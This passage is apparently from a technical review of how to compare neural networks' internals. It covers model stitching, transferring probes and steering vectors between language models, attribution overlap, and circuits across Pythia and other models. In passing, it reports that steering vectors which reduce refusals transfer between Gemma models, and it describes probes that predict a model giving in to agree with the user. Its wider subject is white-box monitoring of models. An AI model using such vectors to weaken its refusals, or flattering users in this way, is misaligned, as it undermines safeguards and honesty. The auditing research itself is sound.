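A gain in accuracy also doesn't show that the sender's representation is better. The colour-only sender raised the digit receiver's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, but the digit sender also raised the colour-only receiver's accuracy, from 68.6% to 98.5%. If a gain showed that the sender's representation was better, each would be better than the other. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%, so some of the gain came from the stitching map.

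Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had already found a hint of this problem when they stitched every layer of 16 small image networks into every layer of the others. Late sender layers worked well in much earlier receiver positions, although the team had expected each layer to fit only one or two close counterparts. They suggested that the map might only need to pass on the class, or that it might be "hacking" the receiver with unrealistic activations that produced the right answer. They measured the distance between the map's output and the receiver's normal activations, but the results were inconclusive.

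### Making the test stricter

Weakening the map doesn't seem to solve the problem. Smith and colleagues penalised large weights in the map while stitching a colour network into a digit network. Accuracy stayed at 99.9% or above with a light penalty and fell to about 10% at some layers with a heavy one, but so did the accuracy of the colour network stitched to itself under the heavy penalty. At an intermediate setting, the colour-to-digit stitch was more accurate than the self-stitch at four of the six cuts.

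Another option is direct matching, which trains the map, without labels, to reproduce the activations that the receiver would have computed for the same input. This rules out some of the strangest results. Random clusters don't come from any input, so there are no receiver activations for the map to reproduce. For a patch of colour, the map would have to reproduce the digit network's response to that patch, which is unlikely to resemble its response to a digit.

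In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found good evidence for direct matching. They tested whether each method rated a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. Ordinary stitching picked the right layer only 64% of the time in one type of image network and 24% of the time in another. Measuring accuracy after direct matching picked the right layer every time. They also trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detectors completely separated the activations produced by ordinary stitching from normal ones, which supports the "hacking" explanation.

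However, direct matching can be too strict. Csiszárik and colleagues found that with direct matching, accuracy collapsed at several layers where ordinary stitching worked well. The map minimises squared distance, so it shares CKA's bias towards high-variance features, and a small remaining error can fall where the later layers are most sensitive. In the original four-input example, direct matching sends a to (3a, 0), which reproduces 90% of the variance in the reference's activations but loses the only feature that matters. It's therefore important to report the combined model's accuracy as well as the distance.

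Direct matching doesn't reliably expose a shortcut either. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* paired a sender that had learned to classify images by a planted coloured pixel with a receiver that had learned from ordinary photographs. On images with the pixel, every ordinary method, including direct matching, gave high similarity scores in the deep layers. This is probably because both networks had sorted the images into the same ten groups by those layers, so even direct matching only had to match the groups.

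The paper's own solution is to train the map on different inputs. Following Nanda and colleagues, the researchers adjust random noise until the sender represents it almost exactly as it represents an original training image. They train the map on these synthetic images, using the receiver's own response to each one as the target, and then test the combination on normal images. If the two models ignore the same differences between images, the map still works on normal images. If they don't, the receiver's response to the synthetic image bears little relation to its response to the original, and the map learns the wrong translation.

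The four-input example shows why this helps, even if a and b are always equal in the available data. A sender that encodes only a produces the same activations for (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), but the receiver gives these inputs different answers. A map trained on both inputs would have to turn the same activations into two different results, which is impossible.

With this method, the similarity between the pixel-based sender and the ordinary receiver quickly fell to chance. Networks that differed only in their random starting point remained much more similar. The method also largely stopped the map from exploiting pixel cues that neither model had seen in training. Ordinary networks had looked similar under ordinary stitching to networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image, but this method revealed differences between them. The synthetic images help only if the receiver's own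 responses guide the training, however. When the researchers used the correct labels instead, the pixel-based sender still passed.

So far, the evidence for invariance-aware stitching comes only from image classifiers. There is also no independent measure of how similar two models really are, so the researchers had to judge the method by whether its verdicts seemed sensible. Text cannot be adjusted in tiny steps as an image can, so the method doesn't carry over directly to language models. (Shared-invariance tests use similar synthetic inputs without a stitch.)

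### What information a stitch measures

Almudévar and Ortega give a precise account of what ordinary stitching measures. They start from usable information, which is how much a representation reduces a predictor's uncertainty about the answer when the predictor can only use certain methods, such as linear maps. They prove that, for a fixed receiver and a given set of permitted maps,

usable information that the sender lacks = max(0, lowest loss of the combined model − loss of the receiver)

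The left-hand side is the information about the answer in the receiver's representation that the maps cannot extract from the sender's. The right-hand side is the stitching penalty, with negative values set to zero. On this account, two representations are functionally similar if the penalty is zero in both directions.

This makes the colour experiments less puzzling. When every 7 has the same background colour and no other digit has it, colour and shape carry exactly the same information about the label. The stitch correctly shows that neither model's representation adds information about the label to the other's, but it doesn't show that the models have the same information about the image.

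A more detailed task leaves less room for this mistake. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations are functionally similar for a detailed task, they are also similar for any coarser version of it. When they tested this on photographs with 100 detailed labels grouped into 20 broader ones, similarity was almost always at least as high for the broader labels. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the entire input, and they define representational similarity as functional similarity on that task.

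They conclude that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. It isn't necessary because two models can keep everything relevant to the answer while discarding different irrelevant details. This also explains how two models can have a low CKA score and a good stitch. In their experiments, stitches often worked well between representations that were not very similar.

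The proof that representational similarity is sufficient for a good stitch applies only when the maps convert each representation into the other without any loss. A similarity score of 0.99 is not enough, because the feature that determines the output can lie in the remaining 1% of the variance. In the experiments, too, a good stitch became nearly certain only as similarity approached 1.

A stitch is therefore more informative when it has to support a richer output than a class label. The language models in the table above had to predict the next token from a large vocabulary at every position in a text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) stitched together models that predict how a simulated environment will change, and tested whether the combinations could still plan actions in it. Several pairs of strong models kept most of their planning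 ability. The receiver had to predict detailed features of the next image, so ten well-separated clusters would not have been enough. However, the maps were small neural networks, so they could perform more of the computation themselves than linear maps could.

### What success and failure say about a weaker model

If a target's early layers work well with the reference's late layers, the target's activations contain enough information to tell the right answers apart on the tested inputs, in a form that a simple map can extract. This is evidence that the early layers have kept the relevant information, but it is hardly evidence against a shortcut. In the coloured-digit experiments, senders that relied on colour passed as reliably as senders that relied on shape. If wrong targets pass as often as right ones, passing doesn't change the probability that a target is right.

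The test is more informative if auditors measure accuracy on inputs where the suspected shortcut points to the wrong answer. If a map relied on background colour because colours matched digits in its training data, its accuracy would drop when the backgrounds changed. Even then, the stitched model leaves out the target's own late layers. A weak model may have a good representation that it can't use, and the test would miss this because the reference's late layers can use it.

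Stitching in the opposite direction does test the target's late layers. If the target improves when it receives the reference's early layers, its late layers can use better input, and at least part of its weakness probably lies earlier. The gain only counts if it exceeds the gain from adding the same map to the target alone. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for two large image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*. The stitched combinations consistently did better than either model with the extra map, which suggests the models had complementary strengths.

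A failed stitch may only mean that training didn't find a good map. For this reason, Csiszárik and colleagues call the accuracy of a stitched model a lower bound. When Mai and colleagues joined DINOv2 to SigLIP2 after the second layer, the combination classified only 25.1% of a set of satellite images correctly. With the same models joined at the same layer, accuracy rose to 51.7% when they first trained the map to reproduce SigLIP2's final features and then trained it on the labels.

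Balogh and Jelasity still regard failure under ordinary stitching as suitable evidence that two representations differ, because the map has so much freedom to succeed. That is reasonable if several training methods fail and the same map works when the receiver is stitched to itself. For a weaker sender, though, the failure may add little to what its accuracy already showed, because a sender that cannot separate the classes will do badly both on its own and in a stitch.

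## If a probe works in both models, do they use the same concept?

Stitching tests a whole representation, while a probe tests for one property. If probes for truthfulness work in both the reference and the target, both models' activations contain something that correlates with truthfulness. The two models may still represent it differently, and it may not affect either model's output.

### Training two probes or carrying one across

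Researchers usually train the same kind of probe separately in each model, on the same labelled examples. This is a weak test of whether the models use the same concept, because each probe can use whatever predicts the labels in its own model. A stricter test is to train a probe only in the reference, then apply it to the target through a map between the two models' activations. Researchers fit the map on neutral text, such as encyclopedia sentences, without labels for the property. The probe isn't retrained on the target, so it works only if the map links the direction that reveals the property in the reference to one that reveals it in the target.

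A probe trained on one model can fail on another even when the two have the same number of layers and the same layer width, as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B do. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares these two models using AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. On trivia questions, probes averaged 0.97 in the models they were trained on but only 0.48 when applied directly to the other model. When each input was described by its similarity to 300 shared texts, probes scored 0.94 across models.

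The four-input example shows why carrying a probe over is stricter. The reference encodes (3a, b), and one target encodes only a. Suppose a and b are always equal in the labelled examples but vary independently in the neutral text. A probe for b trained in the target works perfectly by reading a. A reference probe that reads the second number fails when carried over, because the map can't recover b from a. But a reference probe that reads the first number, which predicts the labels just as well, would pass.

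### Control labels and correlated properties

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and training probes to predict these tags. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was far lower and its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

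Accuracy can mislead in comparisons too. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to tell which word is present. A reference and a target could differ in the same way. Selectivity isn't a perfectly fair comparison either, because accuracy on control labels depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one.

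Control labels don't reveal whether a probe has learned a different property that happens to accompany the intended one. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) showed how easily this happens in an image classifier. The researchers trained a probe to detect horses, for example, and collected images without horses that it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second probe to separate those mistakes from other images without horses. Over 148 concepts, these second probes detected the intended concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for normal probes, although their training data contained no example of it. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between probes for sinks and toilets.

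If horses usually stand in fields in the labelled images, "horse" probes trained separately on two models can both detect fields instead, and a field detector trained on one model can carry over to the other. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore also compares probes with the strongest possible classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of examples. In Alpman and Altun (2026), *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.996 on one collection of malicious prompts, so we can learn little about the models from a good probe score there. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, it scored only 0.76, while probes carried over from one model to another scored 0.95. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes another remedy, conditional probing, which gives the probe a suspected correlate, such as the word's identity, alongside the activations,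 but the researcher has to suspect the right correlate first.

### How to carry a direction

Directions in activation space can also be used for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs to change its output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared how well probes and steering vectors carry over between models. The two need different rules for this, which Chen and colleagues also used in 2025.

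Let h_A and h_B be the activations of models A and B for the same text. Sadeghi and Becker fit a map in each direction:

h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + c_AB

h_A ≈ M_BA h_B + c_BA

A steering vector δ is a change in activations. If we add it to h_A, the mapped activations change by

(M_AB (h_A + δ) + c_AB) − (M_AB h_A + c_AB) = M_AB δ

The offset cancels, so the vector to add in B is M_AB δ. This is the forward map.

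A probe w turns activations into a score, w′h_A. To use it on B, we have to express A's activations in terms of B's:

w′h_A ≈ w′(M_BA h_B + c_BA) = (M_BA′ w)′h_B + constant

The carried probe is therefore M_BA′ w, the product of the reverse map's transpose and w. The constant shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change their ranking.

Suppose model A encodes two quantities as (3a, b) and model B encodes them as (a, b). The forward map from A to B divides the first number by 3, and the reverse map multiplies it by 3. Adding (1, 1) in A raises a by 1/3 and b by 1, and adding (1/3, 1) in B does the same, so the forward map converts added vectors correctly. It doesn't convert probes correctly. The probe (1, 1) in A computes 3a + b, and the probe that computes this in B is (3, 1), but the forward map would give (1/3, 1), which computes a/3 + b. The correct rule for probes is to apply the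 transpose of the reverse map. This matches the forward map only if the forward map is a rotation, perhaps with a reflection, because its transpose is then its inverse.

### Probes carry over better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker used three models from different developers: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts and tested directions for truthfulness (from true and false answers to questions) and sentiment (from Yelp reviews). They steered with the mean difference, which is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. To keep side effects equal, they compared steering vectors that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. A third concept, "unknown", was whether a model could answer correctly, and steering towards it was meant to make the model abstain.

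| Concept | Share of the target's own above-chance probe score | Share of the target's own steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| "Unknown" | 89–96% | 30–79% |

Probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept a larger share than steering vectors did in 11 of 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models for each of two concepts). The choice of rule mattered a great deal. Probes carried into Gemma with the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of their above-chance score.

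The evidence for a difference between probing and steering is weaker than the table suggests. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive under thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. AUROC hides some of the probes' losses because good probes score close to its maximum. Measured by d′, carried probes kept 65–79% of their performance and did better than steering vectors in nine cases. The maps explained only 13–47% of the variance in activations on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, compared with 48–70% on neutral text, so some of the steering loss may come from the maps. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so they aren't independent tests.

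Alpman and Altun tested probes on 30 ordered pairs drawn from six models, using rotations fitted on 600 neutral sentences to carry probes from one model to the other. When the label depended only on the prompt, such as whether a request was unsafe, the carried probes generally kept 94–99.5% of their above-chance score. They did worse at predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, with AUROC falling from 0.82 to 0.62 for one kind of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for another. Some of the loss arose because the models gave in on different prompts, so a probe that accurately predicts the reference model's behaviour can still be wrong about the target's.

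A map that fits neutral text better doesn't necessarily transfer probes better. Alpman and Altun's more flexible maps predicted the reference's activations from the target's more closely than a rotation did, but the probes they transferred scored 0.81–0.85 on average, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. The cause resembles CKA's bias towards high-variance features. About 97% of the variance on neutral text lay in the top quarter of directions, but about 40% of the squared weight of a probe for maths problems lay in the other three quarters. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights in the map, shrank the lowest-variance directions about seven times as much as the highest-variance ones.

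A carried probe can also work without matching the target's own probe. On the maths problems, the cosine between the two was about 0.13, yet the carried probe kept about 95% of the above-chance score. This is possible because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, very different directions can sort the same examples. The carried probe's success therefore shows that its direction is informative in the target, but not that the target uses it.

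### Moving features between small and large models

The models in those two studies were of broadly similar size. Chen and colleagues transferred directions between small and large models of the same family, using the maps from their stitching experiments. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M and transferred to Pythia 160M was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia 160M. They also transferred sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features from a large set, with only a few active at once. The autoencoder from Gemma 2 2B left 21% of the variance unexplained in its own model and 42% in Gemma 2 9B. The error was higher in the larger model partly because features from a narrow model can span only some of a wider model's dimensions.

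Features that responded to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, carried over fairly consistently, while those that responded to meaning tended to carry over either well or badly.

Steering a model's language produced a similar split. Chen and colleagues computed a vector for each of 20 European languages by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on text in that language. They used these vectors to steer the two Gemma models on prompts that didn't specify a language. The table gives the percentage of replies in the intended language for six of the languages.

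| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues divided the carried vector's success rate by that of the model's own vector, and the ratios clustered near 0 and 1. Their calculation exaggerates this pattern in the 9B model. They capped the ratio at 1, so French counts as a perfect transfer although the 9B model's own French vector barely worked. They also counted 0/0 as 0, so Latvian counts as a failed transfer although there was no effect to transfer. But the split is also clear in the 2B model, where every language's own vector had some effect. The carried vector kept less than 30% of that effect in eleven languages and more than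 55% in the other nine.

Each model had a Czech vector that worked, but neither vector worked in the other model. An auditor who tried only the 9B model's vector would have wrongly concluded that the 2B model had no usable direction for Czech. Vectors for languages that were common in a sample of web text transferred better, perhaps because the researchers fitted the map on the same kind of text, which contains little writing in rarer languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the text used to fit the map lacked the special markers that structure a chat.

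In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed a general reason to expect such transfers. They suggest that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) learn projections of one larger, shared set of features. If so, a linear map plus an offset should connect their activations. They tested this mainly by steering Gemma 2 9B with vectors from Gemma 2 2B. For instance, a vector for mentioning dogs made the larger model mention dogs in its continuations. On most of the multiple-choice tasks tested, the transferred vectors shifted the larger model's preference between answers much as its own vectors did. Vectors that reduced refusals worked when transferred in either direction between the two models.

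These results support the hypothesis for two sizes of one model, which is a favourable case. Bello and colleagues note that concurrent work by Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues reported mixed or negative results for such maps. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that a shared tokenizer isn't necessary, but that steering can lose much of its effect between model families.

### Readable does not mean used

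A probe can show that a model's activations contain information without showing that the model uses it. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could accurately detect properties that a model didn't need for its task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count.

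Even when a model uses a property, the best direction for reading it may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one neuron's activation is the sum of a concept and some noise, and a second neuron's activation is just the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which leaves only the concept. But to increase the concept, we should increase only the first neuron's activation. Moving along the probe's direction would also lower the second neuron's activation, which has nothing to do with the concept.

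Sadeghi and Becker found this difference in all three models. They tested a series of directions, from one that corrects for variation within each class, as the probe in the example does, to the plain mean difference. The best probes were nearer the corrected end, and the best steering vectors were nearer the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. In Gemma, the mean difference barely worked as a probe for truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) but still steered the model. So when a carried probe fails to steer a model, the model may still use the concept but need a different direction to steer it.

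### Testing for shared use

To show that both models use a concept, researchers need to change it in each model and see the predicted change in behaviour. They should use the forward map to carry the steering vector from one model to the other, and decide beforehand which outputs should change. They also need to compare the steering vector's effect with that of a random vector with the same side effect, because a model that is unsure of its answer may change it after almost any intervention. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown", abstentions on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently rose by 18–44 percentage points, compared with 1–9 points for random vectors.

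Murphy and Brostow ran a demanding version of this test in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026). For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between pairs of language models on 6,000 words, then used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. The rotated directions had 92% of the steering effect of directions transferred with the best linear map.

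Murphy and Brostow also took the vector difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only language model and added it to the activations of a model that answers questions about images. When the image was a photograph of a dog, this changed the answer to "elephant". Across such tests, the reported object changed only in the region of the image where they added the vector. This is good evidence that the models share directions for producing words. But Murphy and Brostow chose the directions for their effect on the output, so the result doesn't show that a direction found by a probe would work as well.

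*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tested facts in language models trained separately, each on a different language. The researchers fitted rotations on matching sentences and used them to carry activations about countries and their capitals from one model into another. The carried activations changed the answer as intended in 66–85% of cases, compared with 76–98% for activations from the same model. The rotations between the English and German models also worked for six other kinds of fact without refitting.

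Steering shows that a model can respond to a direction, but not that it relies on that direction in ordinary use. Amnesic probing tests reliance by removing the information that a probe reads and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports the main finding of amnesic probing, that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with the property's importance for the task. The removal has to be complete and leave unrelated information intact. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting one direction isn't enough to show whether a model needs the property, because the same information may remain along other directions. Training a new probe after the deletion can reveal whether it does.

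Two models that share a shortcut can pass both steering and removal tests. If two film-review classifiers both relied on the planted actor's name, steering along the direction carried over for that name would change both models' verdicts as predicted.

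## If two models rely on the same inputs, do they reason the same way?

Attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output, so researchers can compare two models without first choosing a concept to look for, as they must with a probe. Matching scores show at most that the two models use the same evidence. The models may still combine it by different rules, and the evidence may be a shortcut.

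### How to compute overlap

Two kinds of attribution method come up repeatedly below. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if one input feature changed very slightly. SHAP starts from the model's average output and reveals an input's features one at a time. A feature's score is the change in output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

To compare two models, researchers often take the k highest-scoring parts from each, A for the reference and B for the target:

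overlap = number of parts in both A and B / number of parts in A, B or both

Suppose two models assess loan applications with ten features each, and we compare each model's top three features (k = 3). For one applicant, the reference's top features are income, debt and age, and the target's are income, debt and postcode. They share two of the four features listed, so the overlap is 0.5. Two random sets of three features would overlap by 0.20 on average, and by 0.5 or more 18% of the time, so a single result like this is weak evidence. With k = 5, the average for random sets rises to 0.35. Some researchers instead divide the number of shared features by k, which gives 0.67 in this example and an average of 0.30 for random sets.

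These chance levels assume that every feature is equally likely to reach the top three. A few features may dominate for almost every input, which would raise the chance level. Researchers can measure the actual level by comparing the reference's attributions for one input with the target's attributions for a different one.

### Equally accurate models often disagree

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP scores of five models of similar accuracy on 24 datasets, using only cases where all five made the same prediction. Four of the models each combined many decision trees, and the fifth was linear, giving each feature a fixed weight. Over 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between scores averaged 0.676 for two tree models and 0.415 for a tree model and the linear one. In 76.8% of pairs, the two models had different sets of top three features.

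Part of the gap is that the two kinds of model can't represent the same relationships. If the value of experience depends on education, a tree model can learn this, but a linear model has to give experience the same weight for everyone. On census data, the linear model's top features for predicting income consistently included sex, while the main tree model's were marital status, relationship and occupation. An auditor checking for sex discrimination might therefore flag the first model and pass the second, even though they made the same predictions.

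A smaller comparison included neural networks:

| Pair | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 |
| Two tree models | 0.717 |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.509 |
| Neural network and linear model | 0.509 |

Two neural networks agreed only slightly more than a neural network and a tree model did. The paper also reports perfect agreement between tree models trained with different random seeds, but this deserves little weight. The software uses no randomness by default, so each pair was probably the same model trained twice.

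In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested which random choices in training most affect a neural network's attributions. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in which neurons were randomly switched off. They compared attributions between networks of similar accuracy that gave the same answer. On tabular data, different starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap, about as low as varying everything at once. The differences were smaller on images. If a reference and a target began from the same weights, as a base model and its fine-tuned version do, their attributions may therefore overlap more than those of two equally good models trained independently.

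Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) had already found low agreement in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, which compared gradients between networks that differed only in their random seed. They concluded that two networks' gradients on the same input were usually only two to three times as similar as one network's gradients on different, randomly chosen inputs. On some measures the gap was even smaller. In a German credit dataset, two models shared 27% of their top five features for the same person, while one model's top five features for two different people overlapped by 20%. In a Taiwanese credit dataset, the figures were 76% and 55%, so most of the high overlap between models was present even when the inputs didn't match.

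Black and colleagues also proved that identical answers put almost no constraint on gradients. They start with a classifier that answers yes when its score is above zero and no when it is below, and an unrelated function whose values stay within fixed limits. In each region where the classifier always answers yes, they add a constant that lifts the function above zero, and in each region where it always answers no, they subtract one that pushes the function below zero. Adding a constant doesn't change a function's gradient, so the result gives the classifier's answers with the unrelated function's gradients, except very close to the boundaries between regions. Training may not produce anything so extreme, but two models can behave identically even if their gradient maps overlap little.

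Most of this evidence comes from small models. For language models, Apicella and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bogaert and colleagues, which found that models with similar performance but different training settings could give substantially different explanations for the same text.

### High overlap for the wrong reason

Two models can have a high overlap because they share a shortcut. If two film-review classifiers both relied on the planted actor's name, the name would score highly in both. The target might have learned the shortcut from the same data or by imitating the reference.

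Even when both models use the right features, they may use them differently. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. One model outputs their average, (a + b)/2, and another outputs their product, a × b. For the input (+1, +1), both models output 1, and SHAP gives each feature a score of 0.5 in both. In the averaging model, revealing either feature raises the expected output by 0.5. In the multiplying model, revealing the first feature leaves the expected output at 0, because the other is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, and revealing the second raises it to 1. SHAP averages over both orders, so each feature scores 0.5. Despite these matching scores, the models give different outputs for (−1, −1), where the first outputs −1 and the second outputs 1.

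A third possibility is that the attribution method highlights a region whether or not the model depends on it. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) found this in two models that use ultrasound videos to estimate how much of its blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Han and Kim measured how much of each model's attribution map fell inside an expert's outline of the ventricle, and they scored random maps the same way to find the chance level.

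They then tested directly whether the estimate depended on the ventricle. They filled the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, which removed its structure without leaving an obvious black patch, and recorded how much the estimate changed. For comparison, they did the same to a control region of equal size.

| | VideoMAE | R(2+1)D |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, as a multiple of chance | 3.55 | 4.20 |
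| Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Cases where replacing neither the ventricle nor the other highlighted areas mattered | 62% | 13% |
| Overlap in those cases, as a multiple of chance | 3.39 | 2.42 |

The overlap scores differ by only 18%, but one model depends on the ventricle three times as much as the other by this measure. Most troubling, the last row shows that the maps still pointed to the ventricle at well above the chance rate when replacing it made no appreciable difference. A case's overlap barely predicted whether VideoMAE depended on the ventricle in that case (0.52, where 0.5 is guessing), and it was a somewhat better predictor for R(2+1)D (0.67).

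Han and Kim compared each model's map with an expert's outline, not with the other model's map. But two maps that centre on the ventricle will also tend to overlap with each other, so an auditor who compared the two models directly could make the same mistake. Han and Kim used a different attribution method for each model, which may explain some of the difference in overlap, but not why both methods highlighted the ventricle in cases where replacing it had little effect.

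### Low overlap without an important difference

Inputs often contain the same information more than once. The expert had outlined the ventricle in only two of each ultrasound clip's 32 frames. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in just those two frames, VideoMAE's estimate moved no more than when they replaced the control region. Replacing it in every frame had twice the effect of the control. The other 30 frames had evidently made up for the missing two. Two models could therefore rely on the same anatomy in different frames, with no overlap in the inputs they use. One film-review classifier might also rely on "dull" and another on "tedious" in the same sentence.

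The choice of measure can also create a difference. If one model's output responds twice as strongly as another's to every feature, its gradients are twice as large, so the distance between the two models' scores is large even though they rank the features identically. Top-k overlap ignores scale but can exaggerate small differences, since two features with nearly equal scores may swap places at the cut-off. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) compared up to 100 similarly accurate networks per dataset and found that top-k and distance measures usually showed very different levels of disagreement. Which measure showed more depended on the dataset and the attribution method.

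Some methods also estimate their scores from random samples, so two runs on the same model can give different scores. Müller and colleagues found that the default number of samples in a popular software package was too low for many of their models. Before comparing two models, it's therefore worth checking how much each one's attributions vary between runs.

### Do the same components recur in larger models?

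Attribution also works on internal components. Researchers remove or replace an attention head's output, measure the effect on the answer, and collect the influential heads and their connections into a circuit. They can compute the overlap between two circuits in the same model, but not directly between models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) points out that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 3 to do the same job in two models. Components in different models can still share a role, a rough depth, a stage of training at which they appear, or a pattern of connections to other components.

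In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, recur in models of many sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tested whether a method that combines several kinds of attention head recurs too. They studied Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. In every model that could do this, S-inhibition heads used information about the repeated name to steer name-mover heads towards the other name, which the name-mover heads then copied to the output. The individual heads were less stable than the method. During the training of one model, a name-mover head stopped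 copying names and other heads took over, but the overall method changed little. Larger models tended to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues warned that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of methods, and that they had tested only one family of models.

Trott's own experiment found a similar pattern in smaller Pythia models, with nine random seeds for each of four sizes. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but the layer they appeared in varied considerably more. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found that the most influential head for the name task was in the last layer of the smallest Qwen2.5 model and in the first layer of the two larger ones. But removing a first-layer head disturbs everything later layers receive, so this doesn't show that the first-layer head itself keeps track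 of names.

Even the most important role may change between model families. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) took three models with about a billion active parameters each and removed heads chosen by what they attended to. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy on the name task, in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
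| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models had heads with the name-mover's attention pattern, but removing them from Pythia slightly improved its accuracy. This seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues, who found that name-mover heads and a related type accounted for over 70% of performance in Pythia models. However, Tigges and colleagues selected heads partly by their effect on the answer, while Xu selected them by attention alone. Backup routes may also have hidden the effect of removing the name-mover heads, because removing them together with the S-inhibition heads cut Pythia's accuracy by 53 points. Xu's results also need some caution because GPT-2 small nearly failed the task in Xu's tests, even though researchers first mapped this circuit in that model.

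Similar roles therefore recur across sizes within the Pythia family, though individual heads don't, and a role that matters in one family may matter little in another. Even a shared role is hard to establish. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a head in a Qwen model that was important for adding and subtracting times. Restoring its normal activations repaired 82% of the damage from removing a group of five heads. Yet the head seemed to carry general context from the prompt rather than information about which operation to perform. When Quirke copied its activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the addition answer gained less than in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation.

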